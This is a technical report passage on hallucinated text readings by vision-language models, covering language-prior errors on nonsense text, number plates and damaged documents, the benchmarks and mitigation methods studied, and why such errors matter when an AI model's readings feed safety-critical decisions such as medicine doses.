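# Hallucination in vision-language models that read text and identify logos, and its effect on safety-critical classification

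## How vision-language models read an image, and what counts as a hallucinated reading

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a written instruction, and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all do this, as can many smaller models that anyone can download. People use VLMs to transcribe scans, answer questions about photographs and extract figures from forms, tasks previously done by dedicated optical character recognition (OCR) software. VLMs often match or beat that software on clean pages, but they sometimes return words, numbers or brand names that the image does not show. These errors read as fluently as correct answers, and they can do serious harm if another system acts on them, for example by letting a web page through or releasing a medicine.

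Most published experiments on these mistakes tested models from 2024 to early 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of them. Each error rate applies only to the model tested.

### From pixels to text

A typical vision-language model (VLM) has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

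The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image became 256 vectors. Because reading text and charts needs fine detail, they doubled the image's width and height for their tests, which gave 1,024 vectors.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the projector in Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into a single visual token. A token is the unit a language model handles; in text, it is a word or a piece of one. The compression shortens the sequence of tokens but presumably also makes it easier to lose a digit only a few pixels wide. A second route for visual detail, DeepStack, takes features from three levels of the encoder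 and adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, describes the patch vectors as entering the language model's context after the projector, just like the vector for any other token. The language model then works on one sequence, part of which came from pixels and part from the user's instruction.

Where text in an image starts to affect the language model depends on the model's design. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared how five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters processed original images and copies with the text painted out. The Qwen3-VL models were most sensitive to text in natural scenes about halfway through their layers. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, which bring the image in at a single stage, were most sensitive in the first quarter of their layers.

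Some recent models have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) gives Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling as examples. Brown and colleagues trained models with and without an encoder from scratch, using the same data sources and equal computation. The encoder-free models did worse on questions about images, even when the team enlarged the language model by the encoder's parameter count. The remaining gap was largest on OCR and charts.

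### How pipeline OCR differs

Pipeline OCR finds the text in one step and recognises each piece in another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a current example, PP-OCRv6, at the Chinese company Baidu (*PP-OCRv6*, 2026). One network marks where the text is. A second receives each line as a strip 48 pixels high and collapses the height, leaving a row of feature vectors along the line. It scores the possible characters at every position at once, and a decoding rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) merges repeats and removes blanks to give the final string.

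The recogniser reads each character from a place in the strip and never uses its earlier output to predict the next character. It still learns something about language, because PP-OCRv6 has an extra branch during training that acts as an implicit language model. Baidu removes this branch before use, but by then it has shaped the shared weights.

The separate steps have their own weakness, because the second network has to work from the first network's crop even when that crop is poor. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin around the text, their largest recogniser gave the same answer for every crop in only 75% of samples.

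Zhang and colleagues also ran a hallucination test, on which that recogniser scored 93.2%, against 85.0% for Kimi-K2.6, 80.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. The recogniser still failed 6.8% of cases, so the result does not support their description of the absence of hallucinated text as an advantage of specialised OCR. Baidu built both the benchmark and the winning system, so the size of the gap needs an outside check.

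A pipeline is not always more accurate than a VLM, either. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional recognisers with five VLMs on printed Arabic books. Kraken, trained on similar books, had the lowest median error, 3.1% of characters. Tesseract, trained mostly on synthetic or modern print, had the highest, 24.6%. The two technologies differed more clearly in the kinds of error they made than in their error rates. Only VLMs got stuck repeating text or put Latin letters into Arabic lines.

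### How a confident error can arise

A generative VLM writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to n.

Here x is the input (the image and the instruction), y is the complete output text, and n is the number of tokens in y. The token at position t is yₜ, and the tokens already written are y₁ to yₜ₋₁. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ multiplies the terms for all n positions. If a model gives "10" a probability of 0.90 and then gives "mg" a probability of 0.98, the probability of "10 mg" is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

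*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the language model generates each token. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks a token, and the simplest rule picks the most probable one. The chosen token is added to the sequence, and the step repeats until the model produces a stop signal.

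The model's token probabilities always add up to 1, so it outputs a token even when the image contains nothing legible. "Unreadable" is a possible output, but it has to score higher than every ordinary word. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for later steps, so the rest of the sentence can be consistent with it.

Language models learn mostly from coherent text, which gives them a language prior, an expectation of what a text will say before they take the image into account. Liu and colleagues edited signs, changing "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". The models they tested, including Qwen2-VL, still answered with the original words.

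An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a sign that says "MMOTEL" is three times as likely to produce the image as one that says "MOTEL", but the language prior favours "MOTEL" by 20 to 1 because hardly anyone writes "MMOTEL". Bayes' rule then gives odds for "MOTEL" of 20 × 1/3, or 20 to 3, which is a probability of 20/23, or about 87%. The model outputs the wrong word with high confidence, even though the visual evidence favoured the right one. The visual evidence would have to favour "MMOTEL" by more than 20 to 1 to change the answer.

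If "MOTEL" really appeared on signs twenty times as often, B would be right in 87% of cases with this much visual evidence, so the model's 87% would be reasonable. A language prior therefore helps on ordinary documents, but it can mislead the model when the text follows a different distribution. In a collection where A and B are equally common, the same pixels make B right only 25% of the time, while the model still assigns it 87%. This mismatch is likely with codes, surnames and doses.

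A real model produces a single set of probabilities from a single network, without separate components for the 3-to-1 ratio from the pixels and the 20-to-1 ratio from the language. Karamolegkou and colleagues estimated the balance indirectly by comparing the probabilities of Greek tokens with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, plausible but wrong words depended less on the image than lookalike character errors did, as expected from the simple two-ratio account. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no significant difference. A fluent wrong word is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the image.

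The effect also varies widely between systems. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak et al., 2026) tested 15 systems on pages in which some words had scrambled letters. Restoring the original word accounted for 59% of olmOCR-2-7B's errors on scrambled English words, 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. Writing text token by token makes this error possible, but evidently doesn't always lead to it.

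### What counts as a hallucinated reading

Researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination in OCR. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, gives the most useful one for this report. It defines a hallucination as text that reads as plausible language even though nothing visible in the image directly supports it, or the image shows something else. Mistaking a degraded "e" for a "c" is still a recognition error under this definition.

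Take an invented medicine label that says "Take 10 mg at night":

| Output | Type of error |
| --- | --- |
| "Take 1O mg at night" | Recognition error: a letter O in place of the zero |
| "Take 10 mg" | Omission: two words are missing |
| "Take 10 mg at night with food" | Hallucinated reading: the label says nothing about food |
| "Take 10 mg at night", then "so take it at breakfast" | Correct reading, wrong inference |

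An omission falls outside the definition because it adds nothing unsupported, but it can be as serious as a hallucination. Dropping "not" from "do not crush" leaves a fluent but dangerous instruction. Better reading would not prevent the wrong inference in the last row, since the reading was already correct.

Recognition errors and hallucinated readings are hard to tell apart in practice. If a model reads a worn "10 mg" as "70 mg", the 1 may have looked too much like a 7, or 70 mg may be a common dose in the training data, and the output is the same either way. The definition settles such cases by what the image supports, so applying it doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model.

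Lee and colleagues give the example of a page that says "prbolem" and a model that returns "problem". This is a hallucinated reading because the output is plausible but contradicts the letters clearly shown on the page. Many readers would welcome the correction, but the task was to transcribe, and the same tendency will also lead a model to correct a deliberately misspelled web address. Lee and colleagues could identify such corrections because they had introduced the misspellings themselves and knew the original words. Edit distance alone would not have been enough, because "problem" is so close to "prbolem".

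They also distinguish filling in missing text from overriding legible text. In the first case, blur or damage has removed characters and the model supplies replacements. In the second, the model writes something more probable than the characters shown. Both meet the definition, but a sharper photograph can help only with the first.

When a model names a brand from its symbol, whether the answer is a hallucinated reading depends on the question. For example, a model might answer "Apple" when shown a picture of an apple with a bite taken out of it and no lettering. That is a correct identification from visual evidence if the question was which company uses the logo, but a hallucinated reading if the question was what text appears in the image, because there is no text. Studies of logos do not all use the same question.

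### Measuring errors and doubt

The standard measure of transcription quality is the character error rate (CER). It uses the smallest number of edits that would turn the true text into the output:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted characters, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of characters in the true text. Word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words. Both can exceed 100%, since a model can insert any amount of text.

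If a model reads "Take 10 mg at night" as "Take 70 mg at night", one of 19 characters is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is about 5.3%. One of five words is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%. Misreading "night" as "nighf" gives the same CER and WER, although it wouldn't cause anyone to take the wrong dose. In a longer document, a single wrong digit has even less effect on the CER. The English pages in Lee and colleagues' test averaged 3,531 characters, and one wrong digit on a page of that length adds about 0.03 percentage points.

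Figures from different studies may also not be directly comparable. Gardella and colleagues kept punctuation and accents when scoring, whereas Lee and colleagues removed special characters first, so the same output could receive different scores.

Error rates can be measured only after someone has checked the readings against the truth. A system in use needs some indication of whether a reading is right before anyone checks it. A model's stated confidence can provide this if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual share of correct answers. Among readings given 90% confidence, for example, about 90% should be right. Calibration can differ between sets of cases. As the motel calculation suggests, a model can be well calibrated on ordinary letters and badly overconfident on prescriptions.

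Abstention means declining to give a reading, or passing the case to another reader. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) define it with a confidence score s and a threshold τ. The system answers when s is at least τ and abstains otherwise. They choose τ on one set of examples and measure performance on another.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers. A system that answers 800 out of 1,000 cases and gets 792 right has a coverage of 80% and an accuracy of 99% on those it answered. Quoting the accuracy without the coverage can be very misleading. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests on questions about text in video, a trained judge decided which answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to accept. Accuracy among accepted answers was 100%, but the number of correct accepted answers minus wrong ones, divided by all cases, was 0.000, so the judge had accepted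 almost nothing.

### From a reading to an action

Classification is safety-critical when a wrong label can trigger an action that causes serious harm. When the label depends on text in an image, the system reads the text, looks up what it read, and assigns the label that triggers the action. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads "50 mph" as "60 mph".

One misread character can reverse a system's action even when every later step works correctly. For example, a dispensing system might handle an invented medicine with a maximum dose of 20 mg. If the image shows a prescription for 75 mg and the model reads it correctly, the lookup finds that 75 exceeds 20, and the system labels the prescription "over the limit" and holds it for a pharmacist. If the model reads "15 mg" instead, the lookup finds that 15 is below 20, and the system labels the prescription "within limits" and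 releases the medicine.

A garbled reading such as "7S mg" would have been safer, because the lookup would have found no valid number and stopped. Hallucinated readings matter so much here mainly because they are plausible by definition. A plausible string is likely to be a valid dose, a real medicine or a known brand, so it passes the simple checks that catch garbled text. Recognition errors can also pass when they happen to produce a valid entry, but they have no tendency to do so.

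The model's confidence in its reading is also usually lost. Unless the designers pass it on, the lookup receives only "15", whether the confidence was 99% or 55%. Some systems skip the intermediate steps and ask the VLM directly whether a prescription is safe. The model may still misread the dose, but it gives no separate reading that a pharmacist could compare with the paper prescription.

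## Reading text that has no meaning

A language prior can often supply a blurred word because the rest of the sentence makes one choice much more likely than the others, but it cannot supply a random string such as "qUtjpy". On a page of random upper- and lower-case letters, each letter is equally likely to be any of 52, so a model that ignored the image would get about 2% of them right. Any accuracy well above that has to come from the pixels. Researchers therefore use nonsense text to show how much a model's accuracy on ordinary pages depends on the words being predictable.

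A low score on nonsense text is harder to interpret than a high one, because random text differs from English in several ways besides having no meaning. Some of these differences would make it harder to transcribe even for a model that did not use learned language patterns to guess the text.

### DeepSeek-OCR, from absurd words to random strings

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of these tests on DeepSeek-OCR, an end-to-end reader that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2025. DeepSeek designed it to represent a page with only 64 to 400 visual tokens. The company reported 97% precision when there were fewer than ten times as many text tokens as visual tokens, and about 60% at twenty times. Among its modes, Tiny, Small and Base use progressively more visual tokens.

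The tests started from 112 English pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens each. Liang and colleagues rendered the text as clean new images, then rendered altered versions in the same way. DeepSeek-OCR's average precision, in per cent, was:

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original English | 88.00 | 95.23 | 97.93 |
| Absurd replacement words | 76.75 | 91.56 | 97.31 |
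| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11 | 88.07 | 93.75 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.70 | 86.55 | 93.99 |
| Random strings | 19.84 | 42.12 | 61.70 |

In the absurd pages, invented words replaced key words, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". The sentences no longer made sense, but the letters still followed English patterns. Tiny lost 11 points and Base lost 0.6. In one sentence, DeepSeek-OCR misread "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast". The altered pages probably also held more text, which may explain part of Tiny's loss. "Breadflutter" is three letters longer than "butterfly", and three of the four replacements in the published example are also longer than the originals.

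The next versions kept the sentences but damaged 5% or 10% of the words. The model wrote "already" for "ayreadl". For "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", it wrote "expected", which matches neither the text on the page nor the original word.

Liang and colleagues do not define precision. If it counts whole words, Tiny would lose about 9 points at the 10% level by getting every damaged word wrong and changing nothing else. It lost 9.9 points with swaps and 11.3 with shuffles, so the damage presumably caused errors in some intact words too. Base lost about 4 points, which means it copied more than half of the damaged words correctly. The 5% shuffle results contain a mistake. Their breakdown by page length repeats the 10% figures line by line, and in Tiny mode every line shows a bigger loss than the stated average of 6.2 points.

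The last version consisted entirely of "words" of two to ten random letters in mixed case. Here DeepSeek-OCR turned "pWxZCks" into "piwZckus". Under the definition from Gardella and colleagues, "Expected" is a hallucinated reading, but "piwZckus" is just a bad transcription because nobody would take it for plausible language.

### What the fall from 90% to 20% measures

Liang and colleagues summarize their results as a fall from about 90% to 20%. Both figures are for Tiny, the mode with the least visual detail. In Base mode, the figure fell from 98% to 62%.

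Some of Tiny's fall was probably unavoidable. A letter chosen at random from 52 carries log₂ 52, or about 5.7, bits of information. A letter in English text carries far fewer, because most letters can be predicted from those around them. A fixed number of visual tokens can hold only so much information, so a page that just fits as English may not fit as random letters, even if the language model has no bias toward real words. Tiny seems to have reached this limit, since its precision on random strings was 27% for the shortest pages and 4% for pages of 1,600 to 1,700 tokens.

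Running out of room can't be the main problem for Base, because its precision on random strings fell only from 64% to 56% over the same range. On the shortest pages, it read 99.6% of the English but only 64% of the random strings at the same resolution, so something about the missing language caused the 36-point drop.

Lower accuracy on random strings need not come from a preference for English words, because random strings also take more tokens to write. A language model's vocabulary has single tokens for common words, but the model has to spell out "pWxZCks" in several pieces. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, it will get a one-token word right 90% of the time but a four-token string only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. This gap would appear even if the model saw both equally well and had no preference for either. Liang and colleagues do not report how many tokens the random pages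 needed, so their results cannot separate this effect from the language prior. Matching the pages by number of output tokens would have helped.

They also conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". This doesn't follow, because a language model with no image could not reproduce a particular page at 88% precision. The image has to narrow the choices before the model can use its prior to pick among them. People read bad handwriting in much the same way, which works well unless the text is improbable.

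Liang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-OCR four-option questions about the pages, where guessing would give 25%. The model answered about 20% correctly from the image, which they attribute to the compression. But it answered only 27.7% correctly when given the correct text, so it could hardly do the task with either input, and the experiment adds little.

Ordinary prose produced much clearer hallucinations than the random letters did. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write stories and rendered increasingly long passages as images. At 2,500 tokens, Base changed "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road". At 3,000 tokens, its output began "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine", although the story was about a phonograph in a bookshop. From 8,500 tokens, it produced nothing usable. The prior seems to cause the most invention when the image carries too little detail and what remains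 looks like normal language.

### Whether pipelines read nonsense better

Liang and colleagues gave the original and random pages to other readers too. These are some of the results, again as average precision in per cent:

| Reader | English | Random strings | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.44 | 89.53 | 4.91 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.37 | 79.97 | 17.40 |
| SmolDocling | 94.30 | 56.77 | 37.53 |
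| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.69 | 56.78 | 41.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98.10 | 46.86 | 51.24 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.83 | 38.04 | 59.79 |
| MinerU | 8.94 | 3.67 | 5.27 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a pipeline system, scored 90% on the random letters, which shows that they were legible. The models that lost 40 or 50 points were tested on the same pages.

The broader claim that pipelines resist nonsense and end-to-end readers don't rests on that one system. Liang and colleagues also class MinerU as a pipeline, but it failed on English too because its detector treated the whole page as a single piece of text, which illustrates a weakness of separate steps. They also say the end-to-end readers lost 40 to 60 points, but MonkeyOCR 3B, which they put in that group, lost 17. With a spread that wide, training and image resolution could matter as much as the architecture.

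Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of two traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, and five open-weight VLMs: LightOnOCR-1B, DeepSeek-OCR, olmOCR-2-7B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They altered Ancient Greek and Arabic prose, rendered it as page images, and scored each system's output against the altered text. One version shuffled the words within each sentence. Another shuffled letters across the words of a sentence but kept each word's length. This second version has exactly the same letters as the original, so it avoids the extra characters that may have hurt DeepSeek-OCR on the absurd pages.

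Shuffling the words had very little effect. The median rise in CER was at most 0.62 points for any VLM in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Scrambling the letters raised CER more for every VLM than for the traditional recognisers, Kraken and Tesseract, in both languages. In Greek, the rise was 12.6 to 42.5 points for the VLMs, 2.8 for Kraken and 6.1 for Tesseract. In Arabic, it was 10.6 to 26.2 points for the VLMs, 2.5 for Kraken and 5.7 for Tesseract.

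The expectations that affect reading therefore seem to be mostly about the letters within a word, at least when the image is sharp. This is consistent with the results for DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode, which also handled absurd sentences but had trouble with absurd spelling.

As Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge, the result could reflect trouble with unfamiliar letter sequences rather than a bias towards real words. Scrambled text still needs more tokens, and Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours. The team measured these shape changes and found that they didn't consistently explain the losses. Real scans provide some separate evidence of a bias towards real words. When the VLMs misread the letters of a word, the result was an existing word 27% of the time in Greek and 45% in Arabic, compared with 17% and 22% for Kraken.

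### Almost-words do more damage than random strings

Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models in July 2026. They changed about 5% of the characters on each of 500 English pages by scrambling the inner letters of some words, substituting lookalike letters, or replacing whole words with random letters. The table gives the rise in WER, in percentage points, for six of the 15 systems they tested.

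| System | Scrambled | Lookalike letters | Random letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Tesseract | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.29 | 1.95 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 2.47 | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

Random letters did the least damage in 14 of the 15 systems. The design exaggerates the difference, because altering 5% of characters meant altering 7.3% of words when scrambling but only 4.1% when using random letters. A smaller gap remains for Qwen3.5-4B after adjusting for this. For each 1% of words altered, its word error rate rose by 0.31 points with scrambled words and 0.20 points with random letters.

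A closer test on Qwen3-VL-4B suggests why. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and told the model to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of scrambled cases and 6.0% of lookalike cases, but never when the letters were random, presumably because a random string resembles no real word that the prior could restore.

Random strings are still not safe, because the model copied only 76% of them exactly, compared with 96% of ordinary words. Most errors were near misses, but 4% of its answers bore no resemblance to the highlighted string. Lee and colleagues found that these answers were usually another prominent word from the same page. If that happened on a delivery note listing several serial numbers, the model would return another item's serial number.

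Altered words also caused errors in the text around them. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3.5-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.35% to 2.18%, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from the same 0.35% to only 0.41%. A good score on clean pages is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a page with a few odd strings.

Lee and colleagues attribute the ranking of their systems to the strength of each one's prior, but they did not measure that strength, and Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose VLM, matched the traditional recognisers in English. However, its score excludes 44 of the 500 pages, on which it failed to produce a usable transcription in at least one version, and its WER rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points on altered Korean pages. The commercial systems tested were the fast or small members of their families, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

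### Whether more attention to the image helps

If the language prior overrides the image, making the model attend more to the image might fix the problem. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues, whose "MMOTEL" sign appeared earlier, tried this on scene text, which is text on signs, packaging, vehicles and other objects. They call an answer a "semantic hallucination" when it makes sense as language but contradicts the letters in the picture.

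Their benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, has 1,730 samples. They chose samples with isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, partly from existing collections of number plates and industrial parts. Some tasks require the model to write out the text, and others require it to choose from several answers, including lookalikes. People scored 96.8 on a combined accuracy measure (F1, out of 100), while GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. The lack of meaning doesn't explain the whole gap, because Liu and colleagues also favoured images with low contrast, odd fonts or partly hidden text.

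To see where the errors arise, they took the first wrong token in an answer and compared its probability with that of the correct token at every layer of the language model. The score for a layer is

S = P(wrong) / (P(wrong) + P(right)).

If a layer gives the wrong token 0.6 and the right one 0.2, S is 0.75. They also measured how much of each layer's attention among image tokens fell on the part of the picture that contains the text. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other. Layers that put more attention on the text tended to have lower S, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for the two models they analysed, Mini-Monkey and Qwen2.5-VL.

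Their remedy needs no retraining and has two parts. The first, ZoomText, estimates where the text is. It picks the 128 image tokens that get the most attention from the user's question, then filters out those whose attention hardly changes between the first layer and the last, on the theory that these are background. The second part, Grounded Layer Correction, finds the layer ℓ that attends most to the remaining region and mixes its internal state into the final one before the model picks a token:

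H = 0.9 × H(last layer) + 0.1 × H(layer ℓ).

The benchmark score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 48.3 to 53.8, Mini-Monkey's from 46.5 to 50.6, and LLaVA-NeXT's only from 27.9 to 28.5. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to check its answer against the picture again added 0.2 points, and fine-tuning it on about 10,000 edited images added 0.8. The method beat both alternatives but left the models far below human performance.

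Most of the gain probably comes from mixing in an earlier layer, whether or not it is the right one. When Liu and colleagues mixed in a randomly chosen layer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 53.1, which accounts for 4.8 of the 5.5 points gained. Choosing the layer by its attention to the text added the remaining 0.7. Mixing in an earlier layer may help because it dilutes whatever the last layers add. Attention may correlate with errors without causing them.

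Lee and colleagues found different grounds for a similar doubt. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a scrambled word drew about twice as much attention as the intact word at some layers, yet the model still sometimes rewrote it. The model's internal state just before it answered did predict rewriting. Of the 20 scrambled words it rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of cases where that state was most similar to the state for the intact word. This explains less than it seems to, because they measured the state at the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of output, so nearly identical states will tend to produce the same answer.

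Other methods increase the influence of the image by subtracting what the model would have predicted without it. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested two of these on real scans. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) runs the model on the clean image and on a noisy copy, then doubles the first set of token scores and subtracts the second. Suppose the clean image gives "MOTEL" a score of 3 and "MMOTEL" 2, while the noisy copy gives them 3 and 0. The new scores are 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 for "MOTEL" and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "MMOTEL", so the spelling that depends on the image now scores higher. The other method, M3ID, compares the scores with and without the image, and gives the subtraction more weight as the answer gets longer.

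The effects depended on the language. These are the changes in median CER, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method and model | Greek | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M3ID, Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| M3ID, Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| VCD, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95 |
| VCD, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50 |

The two small VCD changes in Greek were not statistically significant. M3ID clearly helped in one language and hurt in the other, and Karamolegkou and colleagues do not explain why. Anyone who wants to use such a method on part numbers would have to test it on them first.

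Correcting the output with a language model that isn't given the page was also unreliable. It improved four of seven systems in Greek but made six of seven worse in Arabic. It more than doubled the median CER of Kraken, the best system in Arabic, adding 4.5 points.

### Serial numbers, batch codes and number plates

Serial numbers and other codes are everyday examples of nonsense text. The first seven characters of a serial number usually don't reveal the eighth, and one wrong character can turn the code into that of another real product, batch or car. If a model reads each character correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets an entire eight-character code right only 85% of the time (0.98⁸).

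OCR software often corrects its output against a dictionary or with a language model, but *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) points out that this fails on plates, serial numbers and banking records, where the context gives no clue to the right character. The Arabic results suggest that such correction can also introduce errors into correct readings.

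Number plates test how models read digits and mixed codes more directly than the experiments with altered words, which used letters. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* (2026) compared five VLMs on photographs of Nigerian plates. Gemini 2.0 Flash read 37 plates perfectly, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 30 each, Claude 4 Sonnet 21 and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B 13. Llama also failed completely on another 55, making at least as many errors as there were characters on the plate. The test therefore had at least 68 plates, and even Gemini read at most 54% of them perfectly. All five models are now old. They all failed on three plates because of dirt, blur and darkness, so the lack of meaning can't fully explain the low scores.

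*LP-LLM* (2026) attributes license plate errors to the design of general-purpose VLMs, which doesn't account for a plate's fixed number and order of characters and so can lead to fluent but wrong strings. It proposes giving the model a slot for each character. This is sensible, but restricting a model's output can also increase errors. When Karamolegkou and colleagues blocked every token outside the Greek script and basic punctuation, the median CER of Qwen3-VL-8B on Greek pages rose by 62 points.

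In preliminary tests for *BLPR* (2026), Llama 3.2 Vision read plates better than systems that detect characters one by one, and the finished system uses a VLM as a fallback reader. Llama's readings had an average similarity of 0.82 to the true plates, where 1 is a perfect match, so a given reading is still quite likely to contain an error.

Expectations can help even with codes if they concern the code's format. *Layout-Independent License Plate Recognition via Integrated Vision and Language Models* (2025) describes a language component trained on the structure of plates, and reports that it corrects confusions such as "G" for "6" and "I" for "1". The complete system read 94.6% of 889 night-time images correctly. Knowing that a position holds a digit is enough to distinguish a "6" from a "G", but not from an "8", which also fits the format, so the model must rely on the pixels alone to tell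 those two digits apart.

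## Blurred and covered identity cards, receipts and prescriptions

A dirty number plate may still show enough of a character to tell a 6 from an 8, but if a thumb covers one digit of a card number, nothing in the photograph shows what that digit is. A faithful transcription has to leave a gap there. A VLM that fills the gap produces a hallucinated reading, even if the guess is right. To test for this, researchers need a benchmark whose correct answers include gaps.

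*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called KIE-HVQA. "KIE" stands for key information extraction, which means finding a particular field in a document, such as a date or a price. The team, mostly from the Chinese company ByteDance, wrote 400 test items. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the characters it can't read, and reported that it scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in "hallucination-free accuracy". The trained model probably invents less than it did before training, but the 28 points don't measure that improvement because they compare it with GPT-4o.

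### How the team damaged the documents

The test material has three sources. The team took 100 questions from an existing benchmark, OCRBench, and used VLMs to write questions about receipts from the WildReceipt collection. For identity cards and similar documents, GPT-4o generated 200 templates and fictional personal details, and the team added the details to the templates in Photoshop.

In the OCRBench images, one program located the text and another located each character of the answer. GPT-4o put the characters in reading order, and the team then applied random damage at those positions. The team processed the receipts the same way, and blurred or obscured the answers on the identity cards. The damage therefore targeted the answer, whereas a real crease or reflection can also hide the heading that identifies the field.

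To check what was still legible, He and colleagues cropped each damaged character out of its OCRBench image and showed it to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each model judged the character visible or invisible, and people settled the disagreements. Cropping was a good idea because a model that sees only one smudged letter can't work it out from the rest of the word. But nobody reviewed cases where both models made the same mistake, and the team also tested both models on the benchmark. The check has two possible answers, but the benchmark has three labels. In describing the check, the team does not explain how the third label came about.

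The paper's abstract lists prescriptions among the test documents, but the results cover only the OCRBench questions, receipts and cards. The dataset's public description, *KIE-HVQA* (2025), mentions identity cards and invoices but not prescriptions. The scores therefore don't show how well models read doses. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) uses real handwritten prescriptions.

### What a correct answer looks like

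He and colleagues illustrate their three labels with a damaged image of the word "Beautiful":

| Letters | Label | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, a, u, f, u, l | Legible | Copy them |
| e | Partly hidden, but a person can recognise it | Write it, and mark it as partly hidden |
| t, i | Unrecognisable | Leave a marked gap |

The final text is "Beau", a gap, and "ful". Any English reader could supply the missing "ti", but the rule forbids it because no one could know the missing characters if a surname or an account number were damaged in the same way.

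The team's rule of replacing each unrecognisable character with a space can be dangerous if later software removes the space. If a stain covers the 1 in "150 mg" on a label, the correct output is a space followed by "50 mg", which a program that trims spaces would turn into an ordinary dose of 50 mg. A visible symbol such as "?" would avoid this.

He and colleagues published six answers that Qwen2.5-VL gave without training on the task. In the table below, parentheses mark partly hidden characters and underscores mark unrecognisable ones.

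| Field | What the image shows | Qwen2.5-VL's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name on a card | (E)mi_ _ | Emily |
| Price of a drink | $_.00 | $5.00 |
| Sodium in one cup | _5mg | 15mg |
| Sodium per serving | 1(5)0(m)g | 150mg |
| Time of a transaction | 21:(3)3:22 | 21:33:22 |
| Issue date of a visa | 2025-(0)2-01 | 2025-02-01 |

The first three answers are hallucinated readings. "Emile" and "Emiko" fit the visible letters as well as "Emily" does, and the drink could have cost any whole number of dollars from 1 to 9. In the last three, the model read every character correctly, and its only error was not marking the partly hidden ones. An unmarked "150mg" may need checking, but the model didn't invent it, and a hallucination test should treat it very differently from "15mg".

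### How the scores work

KIE-HVQA reports separate scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. He and colleagues calculate the similarity between an output and the correct answer as

similarity = 1 − d / L.

Here d is the edit distance (the same edit count used in CER), and L is the length of the longer string. If both strings are empty, the similarity is 1. The main reported result is the mean of the three scores.

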